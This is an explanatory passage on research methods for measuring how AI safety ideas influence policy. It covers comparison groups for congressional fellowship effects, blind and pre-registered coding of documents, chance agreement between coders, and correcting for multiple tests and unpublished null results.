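Host offices changed by 10 points and offices that never asked for a fellow changed by 4, so the fellows seem to have added 6 points. This is correct only if the host offices would also have changed by 4 points without fellows, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. The assumption fails if offices ask for fellows because their members are already becoming interested in AGI. In the third row, offices that asked for a fellow and didn't get one still changed by 9 points. Compared with those offices, the fellows added only 1 point, and the other 5 came from the interest that led offices to ask.

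Data from the years before any fellow arrived can show whether mentions were already rising faster in the future host offices, in which case the trends were not parallel. Offices that requested a fellow but did not get one are a better comparison, though a program may have turned them down for a reason that could also affect mentions. A lottery among equally suitable offices would be better still, and a program with more requests than fellows could run one with little extra work.

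The small sample is a serious limit. The Washington Examiner counted only 15 congressional fellows, so one senator's decision to write an AGI bill could determine the result. Fellows also talk to staff in other offices, which would spread their ideas to the comparison group and make the effect look smaller. And since fellows help draft statements, a rise in mentions may reflect only the fellow's own use of the term. How a member votes and which bills they sponsor after the fellow has left would be better evidence of the member's views.

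### Keeping researchers from finding what they expect

Much of this work requires someone to judge whether a passage expresses a safety idea, and they can easily read into it what they hope to find. Researchers should therefore write the coding rules before they see the documents, including, for example, whether "decisive edge" counts as Bostrom's idea and how to code a speech that mentions AGI in order to dismiss it. Registering the planned outcomes serves the same purpose in an experiment. The registry entry for *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026) lists an index of support for AI regulation among its main outcomes, so its researchers can't quietly replace it with a measure that gave a better result. Hatz and colleagues filed a plan before analyzing their surveys and published a list of their departures from it.

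The coders should not know where a passage came from. Someone who knows that a paragraph came from an office with a Horizon fellow may see a safety argument in an ordinary remark about China. An assistant can remove names, dates and letterheads, and mix in passages by people who had no contact with the safety community, such as extracts from NSC-68. The share of these added passages that coders mark as safety ideas directly estimates how often they see borrowing where there was none.

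Two coders can also agree often by chance when few passages mention a safety idea. If each marks 10% of passages as mentioning one, they would agree on 82% of passages by chance, mostly on passages that neither marks. Agreement on 90% is then less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and the coding rules probably need rewriting.

Studies that count safety terms should also count terms from outside the AI safety community, such as "algorithmic bias" or "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a phrase popularized by the World Economic Forum. If these terms rise after an event as much as "intelligence explosion" does, the event probably increased interest in AI generally rather than in the safety community's ideas specifically.

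Researchers also have to publish the results that show no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across their three studies. If all 69 effects were zero, tests at the usual 5% threshold would still find about three by chance. After they corrected for this, the *p*-value of one apparent effect on concern about immediate harms in their third study rose from 0.02 to 0.22, which is not significant. Nobody can make this correction when 20 teams each test one message and only the team with a striking result publishes. If there is no real effect, the chance that at least one of those teams finds one is still 64%. Safety funders and AI companies both have an interest in the answer, so a registry of every study they pay for would make their published findings much easier to trust.
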